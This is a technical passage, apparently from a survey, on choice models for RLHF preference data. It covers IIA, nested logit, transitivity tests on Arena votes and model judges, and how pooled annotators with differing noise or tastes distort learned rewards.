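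The model also predicts that once A has taken first place, the odds of B ranking above C are the same as if A had not been an option. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and *β* = 1, B beats C 73% of the time in both cases. The same is not true of A and B once C has taken last place. Among rankings that put C last, A is above B 69% of the time, compared with 73% overall. Someone who ranks responses by repeatedly eliminating the worst one would therefore not fit the Plackett–Luce model, even if every elimination followed a softmax rule.

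Three responses have six possible orders, which gives five independent frequencies. The model fits these with two reward gaps, leaving three checks, compared with one for pairwise choices among the same three responses. One useful check compares a response A with a response B and its paraphrase B′. If all three are equally good, the Plackett–Luce model puts A in the middle a third of the time. An annotator who treats B and B′ as one answer would always put A first or last. Under the model, the probability of ten rankings in a row without A in the middle is less than 2%.

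Rankings by different people may fail these checks because people apply different criteria. *MoPLEx* (2026) gives an example in which helpfulness scores clearly separate the responses but barely explain their truthfulness rankings. To address this, the paper fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models.

### How IIA can mislead a reward model

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that people's preferences for text can't satisfy IIA because almost any response has near-equivalents. A reward model that assumes IIA can therefore give the less popular answer a higher reward. Suppose 60% of annotators want one answer, 40% want another, and nobody cares about wording. If they choose among two versions of the popular answer and one version of the other, each popular version gets 30% of the choices and the less popular answer gets 40%, so the softmax rule gives the less popular answer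 the highest reward. The table extends this example to other ways of collecting and using labels from the same people.

| Labels | Fitted with | Reward of the popular answer minus the other |
|---|---|---|
| One version of each answer | Bradley–Terry | +0.41 |
| Best of three | Softmax | −0.29 |
| Best of three, split into pairs | Bradley–Terry | −0.29 |
| Full ranking of three | Plackett–Luce | +0.69 |
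| Full ranking, split into pairs | Bradley–Terry | +0.41 |

Xu and colleagues suggest splitting larger choices into pairs as a possible remedy. In this example, splitting avoids the reversal when annotators give full rankings, but not when they record only their favourite. The InstructGPT team split full rankings into pairs, so its method would avoid the reversal. Ziegler and colleagues fitted the softmax rule to choices of the best of four texts, so the reversal could affect their method.

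Xu and colleagues also prove a general condition for the reversal in a population with two fixed tastes, when a language model generates the choice sets. With enough data, training favours the less popular type of answer if the share of people who prefer the popular type is smaller than that type's average share of the responses in choice sets that contain both types. If the model produces the popular type 80% of the time, that average is 50% for pairs, 60% for sets of three and 66% for sets of four. If 60% of people prefer the popular type, training therefore favours it with pairs, is exactly on the boundary with sets of three, and favours the other type with sets of four. A model that already tends to give the popular answer makes the problem worse, because the popular responses split the choices of the people who prefer that type.

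They then trained reward models on answers to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one otherwise. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time whether the set contained one of them or three. The reward model trained on pairs agreed with about 70% of test choices, and the one trained on sets of four agreed with fewer than half. The experiment shows that the failure can happen in a real reward model, but the researchers built the two preferences into the simulated annotators, so it isn't evidence about how people choose.

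For ordinary reward models and direct preference optimisation, the failure can occur only with at least three responses per choice. Pitis omits this restriction when summarising the result, saying that the Bradley–Terry assumption causes misranking when there are many near-duplicates. Some other methods can fail even with pairs, because they use the log probability of a response as its reward. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, 60% of people prefer an answer with ten possible wordings. The trained model gives that answer 60% of the time if the other answer also has ten wordings, but only 13% of the time if the other answer has 100. Longer answers have more possible wordings, so these methods would tend to favour them.

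### Nested logit

Nested logit addresses the problem by grouping similar options into nests. The annotator chooses a nest and then a response within it. As Pitis gives the formula, the two steps are

$$P(k) \propto \exp(\mu V_k), \quad V_k = \frac{1}{\beta_k}\log\sum_{j \in k}\exp(\beta_k r_j), \quad P(i \mid k) \propto \exp(\beta_k r_i)$$

where *V_k* is the value of nest *k*, *β_k* sets how strongly choices within the nest follow reward, and *μ* does the same for choices between nests. If *μ* equals every *β_k*, this is the ordinary softmax. With ten equally good paraphrases in one nest and a distinct response in another, the paraphrases' combined share depends on the ratio of *β_k* to *μ*.

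| *β_k* / *μ* | Share for the ten paraphrases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 61% |
| towards ∞ | 50% |

Nested logit is also a kind of maximum-entropy rule. It maximises average reward plus the entropy of the answer, weighted by 1/*μ*, and the entropy of the wording, weighted by 1/*β_k*. Because the weights are separate, the modeller no longer has to count ten paraphrases as either ten options or one.

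Unlike the similarity correction, nested logit changes the predictions for pairs. Two responses follow a Bradley–Terry model with coefficient *β_k* if they are both in nest *k*, and *μ* if they are in different nests. If *β_k* is 4 and *μ* is 1, an annotator choosing between two responses that differ by 0.5 picks the better one 88% of the time if they are drafts of the same answer, but only 62% of the time if they are unrelated.

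Nested logit requires someone to decide which responses belong together before looking at the choices, because flexible nests could explain almost any pattern. Each nest also needs its own coefficient. In the basic version, a response can belong to only one nest, even if it shares its content with one response and its tone with another. IIA still applies within each nest. With *μ* no larger than *β_k*, nested logit also can't explain the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of an option makes people *more* likely to choose the original. Pitis describes RLHF with nested logit as an open direction.

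### Evidence on IIA

There appears to be no published test of IIA on human labels for language model outputs, though one may exist. Existing datasets are poorly suited to such a test, which needs many choices between the same two responses, with and without a third. According to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), usually at most one annotator labels each comparison.

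*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that language models repeatedly violated IIA when answering survey questions. In the paper's example, removing a rarely chosen answer changes the odds between two others from 12:1 to 5:1. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues note in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) that model judges' comparisons can also depend on the choice set.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran the most careful test, in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They studied Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option in a list, on tasks such as classifying bank customers' questions. They fixed their hypotheses in advance, balanced the order of the options and repeated every choice set to measure noise. Adding an off-topic option shifted the log odds between the correct label and its main rival by 0.20 to 0.23, compared with noise of 0.15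 to 0.17, even when the added option received at most 0.1% of the probability.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the correct label's average probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas the softmax rule predicts a drop to about 49%. But the paraphrase took only a third of the wrong labels' combined share, not the half it would have received in an even split. Jev therefore treated the paraphrase as a partial substitute, which neither the softmax rule nor a strict grouping of duplicates predicts.

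Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the dependence on the choice set, but Jev then picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. A second model, which scores every option separately, stayed close to the softmax rule. Reward models also score each response separately, so the choice probabilities computed from their scores satisfy IIA even if the annotators' choices do not.

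## Transitivity results for labels on language model outputs

A dataset can show a cycle in one person's labels only if that person compared all three pairs among three responses. Most preference datasets contain few triples labeled this way. For example, an Arena visitor typically compares two answers to a prompt and never compares either one with a third answer to the same prompt.

Rankings link more responses, but their format rules out cycles. The comparisons taken from an InstructGPT annotator's ranking all agree with one order, even if the annotator would have produced a cycle by judging the pairs separately. Ratings on a scale also rule out cycles.

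### The missing test within annotators

No published study seems to have tested whether individual annotators judge language model responses transitively. Toyoda mentions RLHF as a source of pairwise comparisons but applies the test for confirming weak transitivity only to simulated comparisons among 3, 10 or 15 items. That test could not be applied to Arena votes as they stand, because some pairs of models have far more votes than others and Toyoda leaves unbalanced data to future work.

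Papers that propose new preference models often say that human feedback contains cycles, but offer little evidence from labels. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) supports the claim by citing Tversky's 1969 experiments, which used gambles, and a 2024 paper on preference models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds its cyclic examples by switching rating criteria within an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. For example, A might beat B on helpfulness, B might beat C on honesty, and C might beat A on accuracy. Each criterion can rank the responses consistently, and the cycle appears only because the criterion changes from pair to pair. The paper's model predicts such labels almost perfectly, and far better than a Bradley–Terry model does. That result shows that the model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that annotators produce them.

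*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applied its consistency checks for model judges to people as well, and concluded that human judgment "lacks strict transitivity", particularly on harder comparisons. Different annotators saw the two orders of each pair, so that no one could rely on memory. The inconsistencies therefore combine disagreement between annotators with individual annotators' errors. The result is evidence against a strict order with no noise, but not against the softmax rule, which also predicts some cycles. The paper estimates that repeating all its checks with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days, which may be one reason such tests are rare.

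### Arena votes and the product rule

The best evidence from human labels concerns votes pooled over many people. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, test the product rule on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 language models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They give each model one score, *s*, and let the steepness of the choice curve depend on how closely two models are related:

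$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = k_{AB}\,(s_A - s_B)$$

The multiplier *k* is 1 for unrelated models. Under the null hypothesis, the Bradley–Terry model, it is 1 for every pair. The multiplier amounts to letting *β* vary between pairs, but this variation can be tested with labels because Bakshi and colleagues classified the pairs before using any votes. They dropped ties and pairs with too few votes, then repeated the analysis on a smaller set of votes from 2025.

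| Relation between the two models | *k*, 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | *k*, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Different sizes from one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

The test rejects the null hypothesis overwhelmingly on the older votes. On the newer ones, it rejects it with a *p*-value of 0.008 after a correction for votes that vary more than independent votes should. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3%. The difference is about eight standard errors, ignoring uncertainty in the implied figure.

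Another single curve probably wouldn't explain this. Related models tend to have similar scores, so a curve steeper than the logistic at small gaps could make votes between them look unusually decisive. Bakshi and colleagues checked this by comparing the log odds in direct votes with the log odds implied by shared opponents. The direct log odds rose 1.28 times as fast as the implied ones for versions of the same model, but only about as fast for unrelated pairs weighted to have the same spread of gaps. The votes are therefore evidence against Thurstone's model as well as Bradley–Terry. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) provides a more formal test of such alternatives. Its null hypothesis is that one curve, chosen in advance, converts score differences into choice probabilities for every pair. If all pairs have equally many comparisons, quadrupling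 that number roughly halves the smallest average departure the test can detect.

A positive *k* never changes which model wins more often, so the fitted model still ranks all the language models and satisfies weak transitivity. It also satisfies moderate transitivity, which holds whenever every multiplier lies between 1 and 2. But strong transitivity can fail. If an unrelated model scored 0.1 below Llama 3 8B, the 70B model would beat it 63% of the time, but it beats the 8B model 64.7% of the time, even though the 8B model is the better opponent.

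Tversky and Russo found the same pattern when people compared rectangles, probably for a similar reason. Two closely related models differ in few ways, so their differences are easier to judge. In the 2025 votes, similar wording predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did, and the models' families added little to the prediction once wording was taken into account. According to Bakshi and colleagues, Xing also found that Arena votes violate the product rule. But Xing's explanation, limited attention, predicts that pairs that are hard to tell apart will look less decisive, the opposite of what happens with near-copies.

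Visitors also called ties more often between versions of the same model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). Counting each tie as half a win lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19, which is still above 1.

Pooling votes from people with different tastes can produce the same pattern, so these results don't show that any one visitor breaks the softmax rule. Suppose every visitor rates model A 1 higher than its older version A′. Visitors also rate A 1 higher than an unrelated model B on average, but half of them add 2 for the style that A and A′ share and the other half subtract 2. With *β* = 1, A beats A′ in 73% of votes and B in only 61%, although every visitor follows the softmax rule exactly. Bakshi and colleagues accept that Arena votes can't distinguish this from an effect of similarity within a single person's judgment.

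A misfit in Arena scores doesn't establish a misfit in reward models, because Arena gives a model one score across all prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Letting the Arena scores vary across 20 topics did not remove the misfit, but such broad topics can't capture every difference between prompts.

The practical effect on the leaderboard is small. On votes left out of the fitting, ordinary scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved this error and barely changed the order of the models. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one, but direct votes between the two can give a better estimate.

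### Model judges on AlpacaEval

Model judges are easier to test because a researcher can ask one judge about every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), using AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of a fixed baseline model. They used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, showed each judge every pair in both orders, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each response.

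Their first measure is the percentage of instructions on which these averages form a cycle, with each response above 50% against the next. The measure uses probabilities rather than single noisy choices, so a judge that followed the softmax rule would score zero, apart from small variations between calls.

| Models that wrote the responses | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
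|---|---|---|
| Each clearly better than the next | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| First clearly better, other two close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| First two close, third clearly worse | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Each close to the next | 8.45% | 20.87% |

On the instructions with cycles, the judge's preferences fit no total order, so even weak transitivity fails. GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when the models being compared were close, as expected if small inconsistencies matter most there. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates are close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell the responses apart and relied on biases. A judge that always picked the first response would score 50% on every pair once the two response orders were averaged, so tiny variations would decide the winner and cycles would appear about a quarter of the time.

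The second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, checks the product rule. It predicts the judge's preference between A and B from its preferences between each of them and C:

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\log\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} - \log\frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)}\right)$$

(The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, presumably a typing error.) The researchers then measure how far the prediction is from the observed probability using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are equal, and average the results over all three pairs.

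GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.112 and 0.143, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26. An annotator who preferred A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% and A to C 80% would score about 0.01. Both models therefore depart from the product rule at least roughly ten times as much as that annotator on this scale.

Part of the gap may come from how the measure treats near-certainty. If a judge prefers A to C with probability 99% and B to C with probability 99.9%, the product rule predicts that it will prefer A to B only 9% of the time. This strong prediction rests on a difference that may mean very little, because a judge's 99% and 99.9% need not reflect different degrees of confidence.

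### Rankings that change with the baseline

Xu and colleagues also averaged the judge's preferences over all instructions and compared 20 language models with each other. They found no cycles in the averaged preferences, but the ranking still depended on which model served as the baseline. For instance, the ranking with Llama-3-70B as the baseline was inconsistent with the ranking with Claude-3-Opus as the baseline.

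A ranking can change in this way even when the preferences contain no cycle. Under strong transitivity, if A beats B at least half the time, A must do at least as well as B against every other model, so every baseline gives the same order. If the order changes by more than sampling error can explain, we can reject strong transitivity for the averaged preferences, and therefore the softmax rule, but not weak transitivity.

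Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge's non-transitive preferences on individual instructions. Averaging over instructions could also cause it, even if the judge follows the softmax rule exactly on each instruction. Suppose model A's responses always have a reward of 1, while model B's have a reward of 3 on half the instructions and −0.5 on the rest. With *β* = 1, the two models do as follows.

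| Baseline | Model A's win rate | Model B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward always 0 | 73% | 67% |
| Reward always 3 | 12% | 26% |

A looks better against the weak baseline because it is more reliable, while B looks better against the strong one because only B ever matches it. Both rankings are valid because they measure performance against different baselines.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every model with every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores. This raised the Spearman correlation with Arena's leaderboard from 95.0% to 96.4% and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. With 20 models and no ties, the Kendall figures mean that the number of pairs ranked in the opposite order from Arena's fell from 17 to 13 out of 190.

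The tournament makes each score depend on many opponents, so an unusual result against one of them matters less. It doesn't make the judge transitive or the Bradley–Terry model correct. Its main disadvantage is that each new model has to be compared with all the others. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a version that chooses opponents close to the new model's estimated level, much like a binary search. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 would then take about five matchups.

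### Removing labels that form cycles

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to make judges more transitive by cleaning the labels used to train them. For each question, they draw a graph in which every response is a point and every preference is an arrow. If the judge changes its verdict when the two responses swap positions, they record a tie, with arrows in both directions. They look for groups of at least three responses in which a path of arrows leads from each response to every other. A group counts as non-transitive unless all its members tie with one another. By this measure, 67.96% of the responses that Qwen2.5-Max judged belonged to a non-transitive group.

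That figure isn't comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's much lower 4% to 8%, because the measures differ. Yu and colleagues count responses in a group, and one inconsistent verdict can put every response in the same group. If a judge ranks seven responses perfectly except that the worst beats the best, their measure gives 100%, although only five of the 35 sets of three contain a cycle.

Ties inflate the figure too. A judge that ties neighbouring responses in a ranking but orders every other pair correctly would also score 100%, even though its strict preferences contain no cycles. A judge with a consistent ranking and a mild position bias could easily do this. A high score is therefore evidence against a total order with transitive ties, which is a stricter condition than weak transitivity.

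Yu and colleagues ranked the responses within each group by number of wins and discarded the labels that contradicted this ranking, which left about 80% of the labels. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge on either the full set or the filtered set, and tested it on responses from seven language models that had not contributed to the training data.

The non-transitive share fell 13.8 percentage points, from 64.28% to 50.50%. Fewer cycles or fewer verdicts that change with position could explain this drop. Agreement with human labels rose by only 0.6 points. If Yu and colleagues measured agreement on the 2,500 human-labelled AlpacaEval samples they used to choose Qwen2.5-Max, the gain is about 15 more matches.

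The version of the paper accepted for the AAAI 2026 conference reports human agreement of 34.4% on the data the filter discarded and 52.6% on the data it kept. This suggests that the filter mostly removes close or ambiguous comparisons. But the softmax rule predicts conflicting labels on close comparisons, and a reward model can't estimate small gaps without those conflicts. Removing close comparisons may therefore give a judge a steadier ranking but make its learned preferences too strong.

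*TrustJudge* (2025) reports that its evaluation method lowered the rate of transitivity violations in sets of five responses by 10.8 to 36.9 percentage points without further training of the judges. How often a judge appears intransitive therefore depends partly on how researchers obtain and combine its verdicts. It also depends on set size. If a set fails whenever it contains a cycle, a judge that chose by coin flip would fail on 25% of sets of three and 88% of sets of five.

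Bakshi and colleagues also tested model judges on sets of three answers, where the softmax rule requires IIA. They offered four judges two answers, then added a near-copy of one. When choices were pooled over prompts, the judges chose the near-copy mainly in place of the answer it copied, and adding it shifted the log odds between the original answers by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). This rejects the softmax form for the pooled choices. Within individual prompts the shift was smaller and clear for only two of the four judges, so differences between prompts may explain part of the pooled result.

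### Language models' own choices

Chawla and colleagues give the most thorough rejection of strong transitivity, but they tested language models on tasks other than grading responses. Seven models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. For each task, a model judged all 1,225 pairs among 50 items many times.

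A model's choices can look intransitive only because a researcher has pooled different prompts, or because the model tends to pick whichever option comes first. Chawla and colleagues therefore ran the test separately for each of the eight combinations of four prompt wordings and two presentation orders. The tests rejected strong transitivity at the 5% level or better in every combination, for every model and task.

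The violations varied widely in size. In a typical combination, OLMo 3 7B's average deficit on the moral dilemmas was 9.2 percentage points larger than a single curve would produce. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess on city populations was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but far too small to matter. Small excesses are also less trustworthy than large ones because the test relies on Borda counts.

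These rejections don't settle whether each model has a total order, but some individual cases are inconsistent with one. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations also appeared on the factual tasks, where there is a correct order, so they can't all come from conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's mistakes about city populations clustered around a few cities, such as Denver.

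The appendix reports no transitivity test on people. It uses human comparisons only in a separate analysis that fits several sets of rewards to the moral dilemmas. The jokes have far too few human labels for the test. People had compared each of the 4,030 jokes with only 14 others, so a random sample of 50 jokes would contain about four judged pairs.

Language models have been more consistent when choosing between simple financial options. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between pairs of gambles. They tested both weak transitivity and mixtures of transitive rankings, and found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 cases, all involving versions trained for chat or to follow instructions. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic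 Preferences of Language Models*, likewise found near-perfect transitivity when twelve models chose between investments. But adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, which violates IIA. The gambles and investments differed only in a couple of numbers, so ranking them consistently is much easier than ranking essays consistently.

Moral choices gave less consistent results. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The models' choice probabilities satisfied weak transitivity in 36 of 60 sets of violations. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

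When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both conditions, and for at least three of them the average ranking differed from the ranking in every individual set. Averaging may have had a similar effect on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4-Turbo's preferences contained cycles on individual instructions but the overall win rates contained none.

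## Pooling annotators who differ

Most preference datasets combine labels from many people, and reward models usually don't account for who gave each label. The pooled labels can break the softmax rule even if every annotator follows it exactly.

### Different amounts of noise

Suppose all annotators share the same rewards, but half have a *β* of 0.5 and the other half a *β* of 3. If pairs go to annotators at random, the better response wins this share of the pooled labels at a reward gap of *Δ*:

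$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(0.5\,\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(3\,\Delta)$$

At a gap of 1, the careless annotators pick the better response 62% of the time and the careful ones 95%, for an average of 79%. A single softmax rule fitted to that average has a *β* of 1.31, and it overestimates how often annotators pick the better response at every wider gap.

| Reward gap | Pooled share for the better response | Prediction with *β* = 1.31 | *β* implied by the pooled share |
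|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% | 1.31 |
| 2 | 86% | 93% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 91% | 98% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 96% | 99.9% | 0.65 |

At very small gaps, the implied *β* is 1.75, the average of the two groups' values. As the gap widens, the careful annotators make very few mistakes, so nearly all the mistakes come from the careless ones and the implied *β* falls towards 0.5.

Weak, moderate and strong transitivity hold because the pooled share depends only on the reward gap and rises with it, but the product rule fails. Under that rule, two steps with odds of 3.7 to 1 should give odds of 13.7 to 1 between the best and worst of three responses, but the pooled odds are only 6.4 to 1. About 270 judgments per pair would give an 80% chance of detecting the failure at the 5% level.

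A researcher could easily mistake this population for one with lapses, because a single *β* of 2 with a lapse rate of 24% gives the same shares at gaps of 1 and 2. Wider gaps distinguish the two explanations, since lapses would keep the share below 88% however obvious the choice.

If annotators are assigned to comparisons at random, the fitted rewards are in the right order but incorrectly spaced. Without random assignment, the order can also be wrong. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and careless annotators compare A with C while careful ones compare B with C. A beats C 73% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. If nobody compares A with B directly, the reward model puts B two units above A, although every annotator thinks A is better.

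### Different tastes

Pooling labels from people who want different things can violate even weak transitivity. If three equal groups of annotators have the fixed rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B in two thirds of the labels comparing them, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds. One annotator who switches among those rankings can produce the same result. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, now called a Condorcet cycle, in 1785, and Chawla and colleagues trace the idea back to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

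Noise weakens the cycle but doesn't remove it. If each group gives its responses rewards of 2, 1 and 0 in its own order, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\,2\,\sigma(\beta) + \sigma(-2\beta)\,\big]$$

and the same formula applies to B over C and C over A. The result is above one half for every positive *β*, because the logistic curve flattens as gaps grow, so two gaps of 1 outweigh a single gap of 2. At *β* = 3 each link in the cycle is 64%, and at *β* = 1 it is only 53%, which would take about 1,400 judgments per pair to tell apart from an even split at two standard errors.

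Even two groups with exactly opposite rankings can produce a cycle if one is noisier. Suppose 40% of annotators rank the responses ABC and almost never err. The other 60% rank them CBA and, given two neighbouring responses, pick the one they rank higher 80% of the time. Under the softmax rule, they then pick C over A 94% of the time. In the pooled labels, A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and C beats A 56% of the time. The minority wins the two close comparisons because the majority often errs on them, but it loses the comparison between A and C, where the majority rarely errs.

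We don't know how often real annotators form such cycles. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with only three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Such results usually assume that people's rankings are unrelated, but annotators agree on many comparisons, such as those between a correct answer and gibberish.

### What a single reward then represents

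No set of rewards can reproduce a Condorcet cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the symmetric example gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved more generally that when labels depend on "hidden context", the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, or average share of wins. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or mood.

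The reason is short. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which requires

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

for every response *a*. The right side is the response's total share of wins. The left side is larger for responses with higher rewards, so the two orders must match. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any reward. It also adds a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps them finite when one response always wins.

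A Borda count can put the majority's favourite second. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses ABC and 40% rank them BCA, without errors. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its Borda count is 0.7. B's fitted reward is about 0.31 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If C were not in the dataset, A would come first.

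Xiao and colleagues argue that this matters less in practice because each pair usually has only one label. Every comparison is then a win or a loss, and the fitted rewards rank responses by the number of opponents they beat (the Copeland rule). A response that beats all the others therefore comes first. For pairs with several labels, they suggest training on the majority vote alone.

The majority vote puts A first in this example, but it discards the vote shares, which show how large a reward gap is. The argument about single labels is weaker because one label records one person's choice, not the majority's. With one randomly chosen annotator per pair, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, and the three labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time.

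Developers might instead want the reward to represent the average across annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward ranks responses in the same order as this average if annotators' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. They also give an example where the orders differ, in which a chatbot advises students on college admissions and most of its users are too well off to need information about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 1 and 20% prefer the grant information by 10, with *β* = 1. The grant information is better by 1.2 on average, but users choose it in only 42% of comparisons, so its learned reward is 0.34 lower than that of the other content.

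Under the softmax rule, people show a stronger preference by choosing more consistently, but nobody can be more than 100% consistent, so extreme preferences count for less than they would in an average. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be a safeguard, because a system that catered to the most extreme users could be dangerous. In their model, each person's choice is certain once the hidden context is fixed, and no method can always recover the order of the average rewards from comparisons. Averaging also requires a common unit of reward for all annotators, which the labels don't provide.

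Their experiment used a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then trained reward models that output a distribution of rewards for each response, and scored responses by the bottom of that distribution. This lowered the rate to 20.3% or 13.4%, depending on the type of distribution, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to about 66%.

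The spread of such a distribution can reflect random errors as well as disagreement between annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both as hidden context, so a response that all annotators find hard to judge can get as wide a distribution as one they disagree about.

### Fitting several sets of rewards

Chawla and colleagues also used their mixture of Bradley–Terry models to look for separate tastes in pooled human labels. With up to five sets of rewards, called components, the choice probability is

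$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(r_{A,k} - r_{B,k})\right]$$

Here *π_k* is the share of comparisons that come from component *k*, *α_k* is its lapse rate, and *r_{A,k}* is the reward it assigns to A. The model has no separate *β* because each component's rewards can be scaled to fit the labels.

Chawla and colleagues fit the model using Bayesian inference. The prior gives reward gaps within a component a standard deviation of 1. The prior for the shares uses stick-breaking, in which the first component takes a random fraction of the total, the next takes a random fraction of what is left, and so on. This lets unneeded components end up with almost no weight. They use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw samples from the posterior distribution, the range of parameter values that fit both the labels and the prior.

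They summarise the shares with an effective number of components, which is the exponential of their entropy:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\Big)$$

The effective number of components is exactly 3 when three components have equal shares. It was 2.57 (95% interval 2.48 to 2.67) for the human labels on the moral dilemmas, which come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. In the largest component, with 59% of comparisons, the labels favor sparing children and pregnant women. In another, with 26%, they favor sparing doctors, executives and people crossing legally. The paper doesn't interpret the third component, which has the remaining 15%.

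Chawla and colleagues ran four independent chains of samples for each fit and checked that the chains agreed, that they contained enough independent information, and that the sampler reported no numerical failures. The human fit passed every check, but four fits for language models failed at least one: DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B on jokes, Qwen 2.5 14B on the moral dilemmas, and Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives. The effective numbers from these four fits, which run from 1.64 to 3.49, are unreliable.

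Convergence means that the sampler has probably explored the posterior well, but it doesn't show that the components are groups of people. The model draws a component separately for each comparison and uses only the win counts for each pair, so the 59% could describe 59% of people, or everyone 59% of the time. Components can also differ only in noise. The population with *β* values of 0.5 and 3 would count as two components, even though all its members rank the responses identically. Chawla and colleagues tested predictions on held-out pairs only for the language models, so the human components also lack that support.

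### Why anonymous labels are not enough

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of single anonymous choices on a pair can separate noise from disagreement unless the labels are unanimous. They also allow for people who have no preference and choose either response with equal probability when an interface forces them to choose. Three very different populations can then give identical labels.

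| Annotators | Labels for A | Repeat agreement | Abstentions, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone varies at random between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The same problem arises when the labels are less evenly split, and collecting more of them doesn't help. A developer therefore can't tell whether to average the labels, train different models for different users, or ask people for clearer answers.

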